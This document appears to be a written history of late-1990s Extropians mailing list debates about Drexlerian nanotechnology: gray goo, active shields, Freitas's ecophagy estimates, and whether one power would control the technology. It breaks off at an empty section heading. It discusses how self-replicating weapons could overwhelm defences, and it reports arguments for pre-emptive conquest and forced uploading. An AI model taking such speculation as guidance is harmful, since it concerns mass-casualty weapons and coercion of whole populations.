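# Nanotechnology, gray goo and active shields on the Extropians list, 1991 to 2000

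## Assemblers, gray goo, active shields and the Extropians list

The Extropians list was an email list where technological optimists, many of them libertarians, argued about the future through the 1990s. The Extropy Institute, a non-profit with Californian roots, started it in about 1991. Members regularly discussed molecular nanotechnology, the prospect of machines smaller than a bacterium that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Members hoped such machines would cure disease and bring abundance, and some feared they could also kill everybody. They disagreed over whether any defence could stop self-copying weapons, whether the first power to own the technology would rule the rest, and whether it would be safer to build artificial intelligence first.

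Much of this started with *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which K. Eric Drexler described a technology that did not yet exist, argued that it broke no law of nature, and expected it to arrive within ten to fifty years. He called it nanotechnology, but other people soon used the word for other things. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) gives three meanings: chip-making at ever smaller sizes (a laboratory director at Cornell), synthetic organic chemistry (a chemist at MIT), and Drexler's self-replicating microscopic robots. The arguments on the Extropians list were about nanotechnology in Drexler's sense.

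### The assembler and the doubling example

Drexler modeled the assembler on the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads instructions from a strand of RNA and builds the matching protein. A ribosome is already a programmable machine on the scale of molecules, but it makes only proteins, which are poor engineering materials because they cook when hot and freeze when cold. Drexler proposed that biochemists would first learn to design new protein machines, then use those to build tougher ones. These tougher machines, the assemblers, could hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece until it bonded there. He thought an assembler could build almost any stable structure by adding a few atoms at a time under the control of a program. The most powerful version would use stiff, diamond-like materials, which the list called diamondoid.

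An assembler, a machine that can build almost anything, can build a copy of itself if it has a tape of instructions, a device to read the tape, some equipment for processing chemicals and a small computer. The complete system is called a replicator. Sceptics asked whether heat would shake such a machine apart or quantum uncertainty would blur it. Drexler replied that cells cope with both, and that some of them copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations.

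Drexler estimated how fast a replicator could multiply by counting its atoms. The parts of his imagined machine came to under 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion for safety. He assumed the machine could handle a million atoms a second. He considered this modest because a fast enzyme handles almost that many molecules a second, and an assembler's arm, some fifty million times shorter than a human arm, could move about fifty million times as quickly. At that rate, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, which is about as long as bacteria need in good conditions.

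Drexler's figure of "over 68 billion" machines after ten hours is correct. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, and if every machine copies itself once every 1,000 seconds, the population doubles 36 times, from one to 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in the same time.

Drexler's larger figures are also roughly right. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the 69 billion machines at hour ten weigh little more than a milligram. Their mass passes a tonne at the 66th doubling, after about 18 hours, for which Drexler allowed a day. It passes the Earth's at the 138th, after 38 hours, for which he allowed two days. Outweighing the Sun and planets takes another 19 doublings, or a little over five hours, compared with his estimate of four.

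The replicator in this example floats in a bottle of prepared chemicals, however, and Drexler notes that the bottle would have run dry long before then. Replicators can keep doubling only while materials and energy last. Much therefore depends on what a replicator can consume, and on whether anyone could build one that runs on soil, leaves and sunlight.

### Goo by accident and goo by design

In his eleventh chapter, Drexler argued that ribosomes limit what living things can make, while assemblers would make all of that and more. Artificial "bacteria" might therefore beat real ones as transistors beat vacuum tubes. They could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He reported that people in the field called this the gray goo problem, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. Gray goo is an accident in which replicators escape control and consume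 the living world.

The chapter's other danger is of an older kind, the deliberate use of replicators by states. A state could use them to make huge numbers of conventional weapons within days, or use them directly as programmable germs. Devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs takes rare isotopes and a lot of hardware, but Drexler wrote that replicators would require "only a single speck made of ordinary elements". People on the list usually called replicators designed to destroy "black goo", though some posts used "red goo".

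Drexler soon stopped worrying much about accidental gray goo. In a 1990 afterword he wrote that engineers would have little incentive to build a replicator resembling anything that can survive in nature. A car needs gasoline, oil and brake fluid, and no accident will enable it to refuel from tree sap. He now thought the enormous problem was abuse. Drexler (2006) later wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that nobody needs tiny self-replicating machines, because desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. He also later dismissed the scenario as "an obsolete distraction" in a Times Higher Education article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*. The 1990 afterword appeared before the list existed, but the list's members never stopped using the term gray goo.

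### The leading force and its shield

Drexler did not think a ban could work. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology by small, useful steps, so a treaty would have no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors who can find reactors could hardly find a microscopic replicator. A democracy that gave up the research on its own would give the lead to a more repressive state. Conquest would not work either, because the conqueror would have to watch the whole world forever. Drexler also rejected a Cold War-style balance of power, because with replicators "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

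Drexler expected some power to build assemblers first. He called it the leading force and wanted it to be the cooperating democracies. It could begin with precautions, such as replicators that stop after a fixed number of copies or that need a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. It could give the public limited assemblers, which would make houses and computers but no weapons, and thumb-sized sealed laboratories that burn their contents if anyone breaks in. Drexler saw these measures as a way to gain time, since other groups would eventually build their own assemblers.

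The time was meant for building active shields, which are standing automated defences made of molecular machines that find and destroy hostile replicators, much as white blood cells deal with germs. The book's glossary adds that an active shield must have built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use for attack.

Drexler admitted that he could describe neither the shields nor the threats with any accuracy. He argued first by analogy that shields are possible. Cells defend themselves against viruses, and bodies against bacteria, and after a billion years they still often win. Defenders also fight on home ground, with supplies and allies in place. But he acknowledged that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can thwart it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. This means there will be a period when dangerous replicators are possible but shields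 are not yet.

The leading force's head start was supposed to cover that gap. With a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, it could stop rivals from catching up, so the shield would face only attacks prepared in secret. If automated engineering systems, a form of AI, worked a million times faster than human engineers, they could do a million years of design work on the shield in one year.

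Drexler's case for shields depends heavily on fast machine engineers and a single dominant power. Without the machine engineers, the defender's lead in design may be slight, and if no one power dominates, the shield faces an open arms race, whose outcome Drexler conceded would be hard to predict. His technical case thus includes a political assumption, that one power gets far ahead and behaves well, which nothing in the biology of immune systems supports.

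### Foresight, the list and the surviving record

Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes as existing to prepare the world for nanotechnology. In October 1989 it sponsored what Drexler called the first major conference on the subject. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that its members kept discussing how to regulate replicators throughout the 1990s. Some people in Foresight's circle and on the Extropians list knew each other, and the two groups read some of the same work. In August 1997 a list member, Forrest Bishop, forwarded a message to Robert Freitas, who was then writing a two-volume work on medical nanotechnology and had posted essays called "Police Nanites" to the newsgroup sci.nanotech. *Active shields / grey goo URLs* (Porter, 1998), a collection of reading on the dangers, begins with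 links to the eleventh chapter and glossary of Drexler's book on Foresight's website.

The Extropians were a small, showy group. *The Subculture*, a history of the movement, describes their space-colonist costumes, special handshake and new surnames. It dates the founding of their institute by Max More and Tom Morrow to 1990, as the community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, reported that they wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. It opened with a young man choosing the body he would inhabit after uploading, which means copying his mind into a computer and running it there.

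The list was private for some years. Harvey Newstrom, a member, recalled in June 1999 that members had paid to belong and could not copy postings to outsiders, and he said that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied largely in capitals and brought up the burning of the Library of Alexandria. That evening More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax: "I have practically all of it since it began in 1991 or 1992". Most of the early record therefore still existed in 1999, though it was unpublished.

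The public archive starts in 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) makes 256,000 messages from twenty years searchable, although a commenter on the post pointed out a gap of about a year and a half between one archive and the next. The list's earlier arguments about nanotechnology are, for now, in private hands. The public sources for those years are the institute's magazine, *Extropy*, postings on sci.nanotech, and fragments. Wilson (1994) forwarded one fragment, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, to the cypherpunks mailing list. It records 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June 1994, on a list that Wilson thought had gone quiet, but not what they discussed. One veteran, in *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?* (1999), warned against mourning a golden age and remembered plenty of argumentative and poorly informed subscribers.

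### The thread of August 1997

The fullest public exchange began on 18 August 1997, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) asked in *Hanson antiproliferation method?* how best to deal with the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. He especially hoped for an answer from Robin Hanson, an economist on the list. Bostrom feared that early nanotechnology might be able to eliminate all intelligent life on Earth before people had settled space and before any "singularity-like event", meaning a sudden leap in technology that transforms the world. He offered world government as one possible answer and asked whether anybody had a better idea.

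He also answered those who defended everyone's right to a personal nuclear weapon with a calculation. He reasoned that one such weapon could kill more than a million people, and that probably more than one person in a million would use theirs, which would be enough to kill everyone.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist, replied that in a world with nanotechnology he would invest in several active shields, each slightly different from everybody else's. On 20 August 1997, eleven years after Drexler had proposed active shields, Bostrom asked whether anyone knew of work on their feasibility. Drexler had told him that a stable situation with nanotechnology and intelligent life was possible. Bostrom tended to agree, but worried that the only way to reach it might be through a stage that no civilisation could get through. On 21 August, Sandberg wrote that he thought shields were feasible but unlikely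 to be perfect. Bostrom (1997) answered him the same day in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, and the thread continued under that title into September.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, predicted a band of "war zones". Bostrom had the opposite intuition. He expected the first nanopower, the list's word for a state or group with working molecular nanotechnology, to dominate the world. Grant replied on 26 August 1997 with made-up bulletins from the Extropians lists of parallel universes, in which members in 1937 and 1337 expect the same of the first nuclear power and the first gunpowder power. The next day, Feynman wrote that "there are already nanopowers" and that the standard scenario, a very brief jump from present technology to diamondoid machines, was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen and later well known for his warnings about AI, debated with Sandberg on 25 August whether programmers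 could improve on blind evolution.

They often muddled the two kinds of goo. Grant, in another message of 26 August 1997, wrote "gray goo" for an infection meant to wipe out all competition, and Feynman used "gray goo problem" for a diamondoid aggressor, against which an army would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship. Feynman, on 31 August 1997, took the subject to be gray goo, which has to live in the wild. Bostrom, on 1 September 1997, corrected him: he meant black goo, "deliberately designed war goo", and even replicators that never left their tanks could give their owner an immense military advantage by making equipment practically for free. The correction matters, because Drexler's point about cars and tree sap answers the fear of an accident and is no help at all against an enemy with good engineers. (The colours also got out of hand. Sandberg, on 28 August 1997, happily accepted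 Eric Watt Forste's proposal of "Pink Goo", for humans bent on filling the cosmos with more unmodified humans.)

By the end of August Bostrom was planning a paper on nanotechnology and strategy that would draw on the thread. On 3 September he listed points on which he thought the participants had reached "a near consensus". One was that nanotechnology will eventually come if research continues. Another was that an immune system would not work unless it was global. Feynman replied the same day asking to change that point, since several overlapping systems might work provided that no large area of the Earth went without one.

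## Whether defences could stop self-replicating weapons

Anders Sandberg made the best case for active shields by comparing them to immune systems. He wrote in August 1997 that immune systems do a fairly good job against "natural 'goo'", as the survival of animals shows. But they use a lot of energy, and he thought animals had evolved sex, with all its complications, partly to improve their odds. He expected shields to work in the same imperfect way.

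Sandberg had little faith in the alternative of keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. He argued that a government that tried would have to watch every disgruntled expert and every nerd in a basement, and would become a police state without ever being sure it had succeeded. He therefore advised running several different shields. An attacker who knows a defence can design around it, as the AIDS virus exploits the immune system, so he wanted people to evolve their defences as well as design them, and to keep the details secret.

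On 25 August Sandberg sketched such a system for a body, a factory or a city. It has an inert skin, perhaps of diamond, and similar walls divide the inside into compartments he called cells. Small immune devices patrol the cells, compare their surface markings with a secret list and occasionally take one apart to check its contents. If they find an infection, they destroy the whole cell or throw it out. Protected factories deep inside make the devices, which can be simple because they never need to copy themselves. He later added a "nanoscar", in which the cells around an infection turn into solid diamondoid and seal it in. He argued that losing a few cells is bearable if it also removes the threat. He ended the sketch by asking what the obvious holes were.

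### Destruction by induction

Nick Bostrom had already questioned the comparison with disease. He doubted that it would hold for weapons an enemy had designed, since natural parasites evolved, though he allowed that designed defences might offset the enemy's advantage. He also asked whether it might be much easier to blow a hole in a wall than to rebuild it. Sandberg replied that the same was true of skin, and that he would leave if he noticed something near him turning matter into TNT.

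Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the immune system, which others admired as a defence, showed the attacker's advantage. It is unimaginably more sophisticated than a virus, Yudkowsky wrote, yet people still catch colds. A virus as sophisticated as the immune system would win at once, because "it is easier to destroy than create". Sandberg pointed out that an adult carries about a kilogram of immune cells, which viruses do not easily get past, and complained that Yudkowsky was repeating a mantra instead of comparing the strengths of the two sides.

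On 26 August Yudkowsky set out an argument for the mantra. He imagined Sandberg's city surrounded by a sea of hostile replicators. Some of them attack one cell of the city, and the cell and its attackers destroy each other. Plenty of replicators remain to do the same to the next cell, so the city keeps shrinking. If attackers can always destroy one more cell, they can destroy them all. He called this "destruction by induction", after the mathematical method of proof.

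He thought the city could survive only if no attack could destroy a single cell, or if the city grew back faster than the sea destroyed it. If each round of attack destroys *d* cells and the city regrows *r* before the next round, a city of *N* cells lasts about *N*/(*d* − *r*) rounds when *r* is less than *d*, and forever when *r* is at least *d*. Yudkowsky looked for defences that would meet one of these conditions. He considered superdense matter, screens that heal around a breach, and flight into space, where the pursuers would no longer have overwhelming resources. Most of these needed stranger physics than the attacks did. The defence he found really hopeful was a city that could quickly expand into the zones the fighting had cleared.

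The induction is valid, but its conclusion depends on *d* and *r*, and nobody on the list had a value for either. Yudkowsky asked how he could make quantitative comparisons between systems that did not exist. That was a reasonable reply, but without such comparisons neither he nor Sandberg could say who would win.

Sandberg's scar was a third option. Yudkowsky rejected it on 28 August, arguing that if a material can stop the attackers, the city should build its outer wall from it before any invasion. This overlooks part of Sandberg's point. Invaders sealed in a compartment have only the energy they find there, while those outside the wall can draw on the whole sea, so a barrier too weak for the outer wall might still hold inside. Yudkowsky partly conceded this in the same message, where he accepted trapping a lone spore in something solid, heating it to a few thousand degrees and throwing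 it into the city's reactor.

### Islands and seas

Sandberg had by then admitted that slowing the attackers would not be enough to win. He proposed "antibodies", very simple machines that would each stick to one kind of hostile replicator and clump it into an inert mass. "Macrophages" would then take it apart. He argued that the city could make these machines faster than the enemy could grow, because the enemy had to copy itself, break in and defend itself all at once. Yudkowsky accepted clumping as a real advantage for defence, though he wondered about explosives. His main answer was that the attackers could do all this too, so "the tactical symmetry remains unbroken". If they held a cubic millimetre of their own, they could keep their breeding machines in the middle, surround them with guards, and send out antibodies against the city's antibodies.

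Yudkowsky argued that if tactics are equal, the side with more material wins, and he thought the sea had more. He concluded that immune machines would have to be everywhere, in the air, the water and even the Earth's molten core, so that hostile replicators never got beyond scattered spores. Bostrom agreed the next day that a local system "wouldn't stand a chance against black goo".

In the same message, Yudkowsky insisted that any defence had to face nuclear weapons, since an enemy would use them, but conceded that a city with layered defences might survive a nuclear strike. It would lose a layer, but might rebuild it before the enemy crossed the radioactive ground. Bostrom asked whether this meant he had lost confidence in destruction by induction. Strictly it did not, because a city that rebuilds in time is one of Yudkowsky's two exceptions. But his claim that defence must fail now depended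 on how fast cities rebuild. Yudkowsky still thought it quite possible that the attackers win on every planet, every time, and proposed moving everyone into separate space colonies before anybody released the technology. Bostrom called the belief that an effective defence must exist "blind faith" and suspected an ideological prejudice behind it.

Several members opposed a global system. Curt Adams wrote that his own immune system worked well without being global. He argued that every immune system fails at some point and that the failure of a global one would be final, so only many local ones would do. Sandberg imagined islands or nations, each with its own immune system, and an unprotected biosphere outside. Mark Grant observed that living things have spent billions of years as islands in a sea of natural goo. Their survival is good evidence that islands can withstand evolved microbes, which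 gain little by wiping out their hosts, but much weaker evidence that they could withstand an enemy who wants everybody dead.

In his revised list of agreed points, on 4 September, Bostrom accepted Feynman's amendment that several overlapping systems would be enough. He also stated the rule about seas more generally, saying that above a certain level of technology the sea beats the island, "whether the 'island' is a malevolent spore or a city". Yudkowsky added the condition that both sides have equal technology, and agreed that a personal immune system could cope with spores.

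The argument that a lone city could not defend itself also favours a shield that is already in place everywhere, because the attacker is then the isolated one. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument was much more about who spreads across the world first than about whether defence is possible.

### What the replicators would eat

On 25 August Sandberg argued that energy would limit the growth of a sea of replicators. Living things are the Earth's main store of energy-rich chemicals, so they are the easiest target. Rock lies in a deep energy minimum, so a machine that fed on it would grow slowly and pose little threat. Sunlight supplies at most about 1,000 watts per square metre.

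Bostrom replied that if any compound is more tightly bound than natural rock, turning rock into it releases energy, and the machines need only a little energy to start. He added that slow digestion would hardly matter because the number of machines grows exponentially. His argument depends on such a compound existing. Sandberg had said he could see none, and Bostrom named none, though he thought science could already settle the question. Robert Freitas later agreed with Sandberg. He calculated in 2000 that natural radioactivity in rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while working nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Rock-dwelling machines that lived on sunlight, which he called gray lichens, would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of all life on land even if they covered every continent.

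The energy argument is weaker for weapons, because living things hold plenty of energy. Bostrom wrote that an attacker with a forest to burn could spare the energy of a few tonnes of TNT about as easily as a billionaire could buy a Mars bar. Sandberg had tried to estimate how long replicators would need to mine the uranium for a nuclear bomb. He assumed that the bomb would need ten kilograms of uranium-235, and that each tonne of crust contains two grams of uranium, 0.72 percent of it uranium-235. He calculated that the replicators would have to mine 7,000 tonnes of rock and guessed that this would take about a week. His figures actually give nearly 700,000 tonnes, which strengthens his case that people should worry less about home-grown nuclear bombs than about "nano-ebola".

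Lyle Burkhead (1999), in *LIST*, announced a spoof mailing list for "Gooies", who wanted to bring about gray goo as fast as possible. When people objected, he called gray goo an absurd fantasy. He argued that artificial organisms will come in all sizes, like natural ones, and that microscopic life will have no more advantage over large life in the future than it has now. Yudkowsky replied sarcastically that he was glad to learn that submarines would never outswim fish. In a passage that Burkhead quoted, he added that replicators need not compete with a rabbit as a whole, because once they beat its cells, "the rabbit ceases to exist". Eugene Leitl thought a military replicator might well give rise to a fine new ecosystem, but that humans would not be there to see it. Greg Burch, a vice president of the Extropy Institute, noted that computer viruses cause havoc without any general intelligence.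 He argued that a molecular weapon would likewise need only the ability to copy itself, and could fall well short of a general-purpose assembler.

Burkhead was disputing the image of a spreading slime, but his critics were worried about dying, and his answer conceded most of that concern. He wrote that rabbits in their present form would probably cease to exist eventually, and that humans would too.

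### Freitas's numbers

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, April 2000) supplied the calculations that Sandberg had wanted. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for machines eating the environment. He assumed that the simplest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing held them back, its descendants could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours. They would need three or four weeks to spread around the globe on the wind from a single point, but an attacker could release them at many points at once.

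What does hold them back, in his account, is heat. Following an estimate of Drexler's, he assumed that building a kilogram of diamondoid machinery gives off about 100 megajoules. The Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more, so faster eating means a hotter planet. His formula for the final doubling, when the machines consume the last half of the biosphere, is

*t* = *E* / (2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

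where *t* is the time in seconds, *E* the heat released in joules, *T* the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins, and the last number the incoming sunlight in watts. His *E* comes to about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth warms by 4°C, from 281 to 285 kelvins, *t* is about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months. This is his headline figure of about 20 months, for attackers slow enough to stay near the limit of what climatologists would notice at once.

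The figure is rough. It covers only the last doubling, and by a rule Freitas uses elsewhere in the paper, the whole heat-limited stage would last twice as long, or more than three years. On the other hand, he applies Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram to all the living matter, though Drexler meant it for finished machines and Freitas expected at most 23 percent of the living matter to become machines. Correcting that would cut the time to a quarter or less.

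Faster attackers run hotter, and at an average temperature of 300 kelvins, 19 degrees above Freitas's starting point, the last 17 doublings take about seven months. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every case early. That conclusion does not fit easily with airborne replicators made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which could feed on air and sunlight. Only three and a half hours would pass between the first detectable dimming of the sun and a blacked-out sky. Freitas proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites to sweep the atmosphere with a fine net in about a day.

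For deliberate attacks he described a strategy of "Build/Destroy", in which the machines multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and kill. He said defenders would have three advantages while the machines multiply: they can stockpile their own machines beforehand, those machines do not have to replicate, and wrecking a complicated machine is easier than building one. Once the killing starts, only the stockpile remains a full advantage. Defenders would therefore have to search for the attacking machines early and everywhere. Inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth for 100 seconds once a year would take about 10²¹ robots, with a total volume of 1,000 cubic metres and a power supply of ten gigawatts.

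### The list's reply

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for the hard numbers but challenged his assumptions. The 20-month case requires attackers who expect to consume the whole biosphere unnoticed, and Finney objected that people would notice the loss of New York even if the planet had not warmed by more than four degrees. An attacker who accepts being noticed at some point can work faster, and can also build machines that give off less heat. Freitas estimated that green plants use 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and at 10 megajoules the seven months shrink to about three weeks. Finney went too far when he added that the best conceivable design might finish in 76 seconds, because that figure ignores heat and assumes a copying time Freitas thought probably unachievable.

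His strongest complaint was that the two sides were mismatched, since the defenders' robots can enter and check every cell on the planet while the attackers' robots cannot match the efficiency of a leaf. By the time anyone could build such a shield, he wrote, gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over. He also noticed that Freitas's defenders win because destroying is easier than creating, an old slogan that had previously been used to argue for the attackers' advantage. Peter McCluskey, on another list, questioned whether the waste heat had to slow the replicators at all.

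Yudkowsky, whom Freitas had thanked for comments on a draft, agreed with Finney about nearly everything. He doubted that nets would easily catch military replicators, and argued that if sentries in the body could detect intruders, the intruders could presumably detect the sentries and hide. He compared the paper to a proof that the Internet is secure because transistors reliably reject wrong passwords. He expected diamondoid fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons to come first, so he thought the paper would not show "a safe path to nanotechnology" even if every detail were true. Charlie Stross expected most outbreaks to be failed experiments, but thought a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in Tokyo, would make its replicators stealthy and probably far more efficient than any accidental mutant.

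These objections weaken Freitas's reassurance about defence more than his physics. He showed that a fast attack on the whole biosphere would produce a lot of heat unless its designers were very good, and nobody on the list refuted that, but he did not show that defenders with warning of the attack could stop it. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he and Ralph Merkle called countermeasures feasible but said they would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

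### Machines that cannot run wild

Accidents are an easier problem than weapons, because the builder also wants to prevent them. In 1997 Bostrom proposed designing replicators so that any one mutation, or any few, would leave a machine unable to reproduce. Only a "cosmic coincidence" could then produce a viable mutant. Sandberg agreed that most makers would take such precautions, since products that evolved would hurt their business. Yudkowsky suggested going further and avoiding self-copying machines altogether. Ten machines could instead cooperate to build one more, following plans broadcast from outside. He did not think it mattered that this would be slower.

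The Foresight Institute turned similar ideas into rules called the Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 whose participants included Drexler, Merkle and Burch. The draft of June 2000 forbade artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Builders could meet the rule with a broadcast architecture, in which the machine carries no instructions of its own, or with the laboratory "vitamin" that Drexler had suggested in 1986. A later version, from October 2004, compared a machine taken out of such a system to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

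Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (*Nanotechnology*, 2004), arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Drexler repeated the argument in 2006. If so, a manufacturer has no commercial reason to build anything that could escape. Drexler said the laws of physics still allowed runaway replicators, but nobody could build one with the tools of 2004.

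The Guidelines were voluntary and would not bind an enemy. Bostrom had already described someone spraying replicators over a forest from a small aeroplane at night. He wrote that most people would never do this, but one would be enough. In the Times Higher Education, Drexler called gray goo a distraction from serious matters, including strategic competition between those who might build the technology.

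## Whether one power would control nanotechnology

Bostrom's calculation about personal nuclear weapons holds for a population of any size. If each of *N* people has a weapon that kills *K* others, and a fraction *p* of the owners use it, then *pNK* people die, which is the whole population once *pK* reaches 1. On Bostrom's figures, about six thousand bombers would have been enough to kill the nearly six billion people alive in 1997.

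This overcounts the dead, because some bombs would hit the same people and many people live far from any city. Those corrections hardly matter for a weapon that copies itself, since one release might kill everybody and only one owner among billions would need to be willing to use it. Hal Finney disagreed with Bostrom about what the first owners of nanotechnology would do, but he agreed, writing on 2 September, that if everyone had the power to destroy the world, "it would be destroyed".

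A member who posted as YakWax drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. If one person in a million is a maniac, YakWax replied, a million others can make sure that their defences will stop him, provided nobody has banned them from learning how. This argument assumes that effective defences are possible, which nobody on the list could show.

Few members thought a government could keep the technology out of the maniac's hands. Dan Clemmensen pointed out that nuclear weapons need large plants that are hard to hide. The only way he could think of to control nanotechnology was invasive surveillance of the entire population, and he was not sure even that would help. Sandberg said he could easily buy a dangerous amount of ammonium nitrate, because it is in common use, but doubted he could get the ingredients for nerve gas, because the authorities watch them. He expected nanotechnology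 to offer weapons that could be made secretly from untraceable materials. He thought hunting the makers would make them more secretive, and the threat of retaliation would not deter the deranged. He therefore expected policing to lead to a police state that still failed to stop such weapons.

### A single authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that one entity or a small group would end up controlling nanotechnology. On 24 August he described three possible outcomes. A benevolent and libertarian ruler would release machines programmed to end hunger and old age, but would bar everyone from working at the molecular level. Under a benevolent authoritarian, one man would stay in real life and the rest would "play tennis in VR". If the ruler was malevolent, free humanity's only hope would be an immediate nuclear attack, since people can survive fallout but not molecular warfare. Yudkowsky insisted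 that the ruler would have no right to coerce anyone, but did not explain who would prevent it.

Yudkowsky gave a reason the next day, arguing that destructive power, unlike political power, does not become less dangerous when it is divided among more people. Deterrence works only while a first strike is likely to fail, he wrote, so if nanotechnology made a first strike likely enough to succeed, it should be confined to a single group. Bostrom agreed, and added that the group could be democratic.

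On 28 August Yudkowsky wrote that three or four nanopowers would be about as stable as the nuclear powers, apart from the difference in first-strike odds, but that with more than a hundred, "We'd be doomed. QED." He gave no proof, but a simple model illustrates his point. If each power independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting the final war in any year, four powers have about a 4 percent chance of destroying the world within ten years, and a hundred have about a 63 percent chance. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for illustration, and the results depend heavily on it and on the assumption that the powers don't restrain one another.

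Bostrom thought that even three or four powers were too many to last, because a small lead could be enough for one to defeat the others. He wrote on 28 August that nanotechnology would come in generations, and that some of these might differ enormously from the next in military value. The first power to reach such a next generation would have "an easy match" against a rival still using the previous one, even if development had been long and slow overall. He expected the leading power to offer its rivals a negotiated merger, destroy any hostile power that refused, and then expand into space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. He had noted the day before that it could also easily repair any damage from the war.

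Bostrom also looked for a way to keep some freedom in such a world. In his "Safe Libertarian Future" scenario, people who value independence above everything see that some mad person will eventually design a doomsday virus. They all upload, leaving only one robot able to act in the physical world, wired to obey only majority decisions. In the virtual world, each of them can do anything except commit mass murder, because the virtual physics does not allow destructive nanomachines. Bostrom knew of no other way a nearly libertarian society without a guardian could survive long after strong nanotechnology arrived.

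A member called den Otter asked whether people who refused to upload would be forced to, and Bostrom answered "Yes." Den Otter also asked what would happen if someone wrecked the robot. Bostrom said he had used "the robot" as a figure of speech for millions of self-copying probes. Den Otter preferred that small groups leave Earth in different directions until a million light years separated them. Bostrom replied that they would need temporary accommodation for the next million years or so.

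The compulsion this scenario requires is a harder problem than the robot. Somebody would have to force every unwilling person on Earth into the computer before the scenario could do without a guardian, and whoever could do that would already be the single power that libertarians feared. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea earlier and dropped it for the more practical reason that nobody would help you if you announced the plan.

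Mark Grant complained that Bostrom seemed to be on the side of the Borg, the species in *Star Trek* that absorbs all others into one mind. Bostrom denied siding with anyone. He said he had discussed only what was likely to happen, and that people should not let their desires influence their estimates. His account of what he had discussed is fair for his claim about the first nanopower, but it fits the upload scheme less well, since he had offered that as a solution.

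### War zones, gunpowder and the atomic monopoly

The "war zones" that had provoked Bostrom's claim came from Finney's disagreement with Yudkowsky, who had argued from viruses that destroying is easier than creating. Finney answered on 25 August that a virus mainly reproduces, and any destruction is largely a side effect. Goo must also reproduce and protect itself, he argued, so it is as open to attack as the things it eats. He therefore compared the conflict to lions attacking bears rather than predators attacking prey. He predicted relatively stable regions of cooperating replicators with shifting bands of war between them. He thought the "good guys" might even have an advantage, because the madmen would attack one another as well.

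Bostrom replied that someone could design machines whose only goal was destruction. He also said Finney had assumed many armed parties from the start, a situation that could arise only if the first nanopower had failed to take over. He doubted the war zones would be stable in any case, but admitted he had no short explanation why.

Grant joked about earlier Extropians lists worrying over the first power to have gunpowder, but he was seriously arguing that a balance of power soon follows whenever several groups can develop a new technology. He wrote that a nanotechnological world war would be terrible, but not one-sided "unless we deliberately make it so". He conceded that, unlike in the past, one group might already be strong enough to prevent competing research. Bostrom replied that this was one of his main reasons for expecting a single winner.

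Yudkowsky answered that gunpowder could never subdue an enemy within days. Nuclear weapons could have, he wrote, "but we didn't". His reply weakens both Grant's argument and Bostrom's. In the closest precedent anyone on the list could name, the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. No other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, yet the United States chose not to conquer the world.

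Finney thought most people would refuse to kill innocents "whose only crime is to be potential future competitors", even if the game theory was good. He also thought the first laboratories would more probably start work on countermeasures than upload everybody by force, which would take unusual arrogance and huge feats of engineering. On 4 September he argued that a surprise attack on the Soviet Union after 1945 would have turned America into a feared tyrant, and that the world was very likely better off because America had held back, even after decades of Cold War.

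The usual practical objection to such attacks is that survivors will hate the attacker and eventually strike back, but Finney accepted that a nanotechnological attack might leave no survivors. He argued instead that evil acts corrupt those who commit them. In his view, a power that had exterminated everyone else would imagine new enemies, suppress its own variety and end as a nearly mindless plague. He called this "a pretty fuzzy argument", and even if true, it would be little comfort to the victims.

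### Thousands of genius-years

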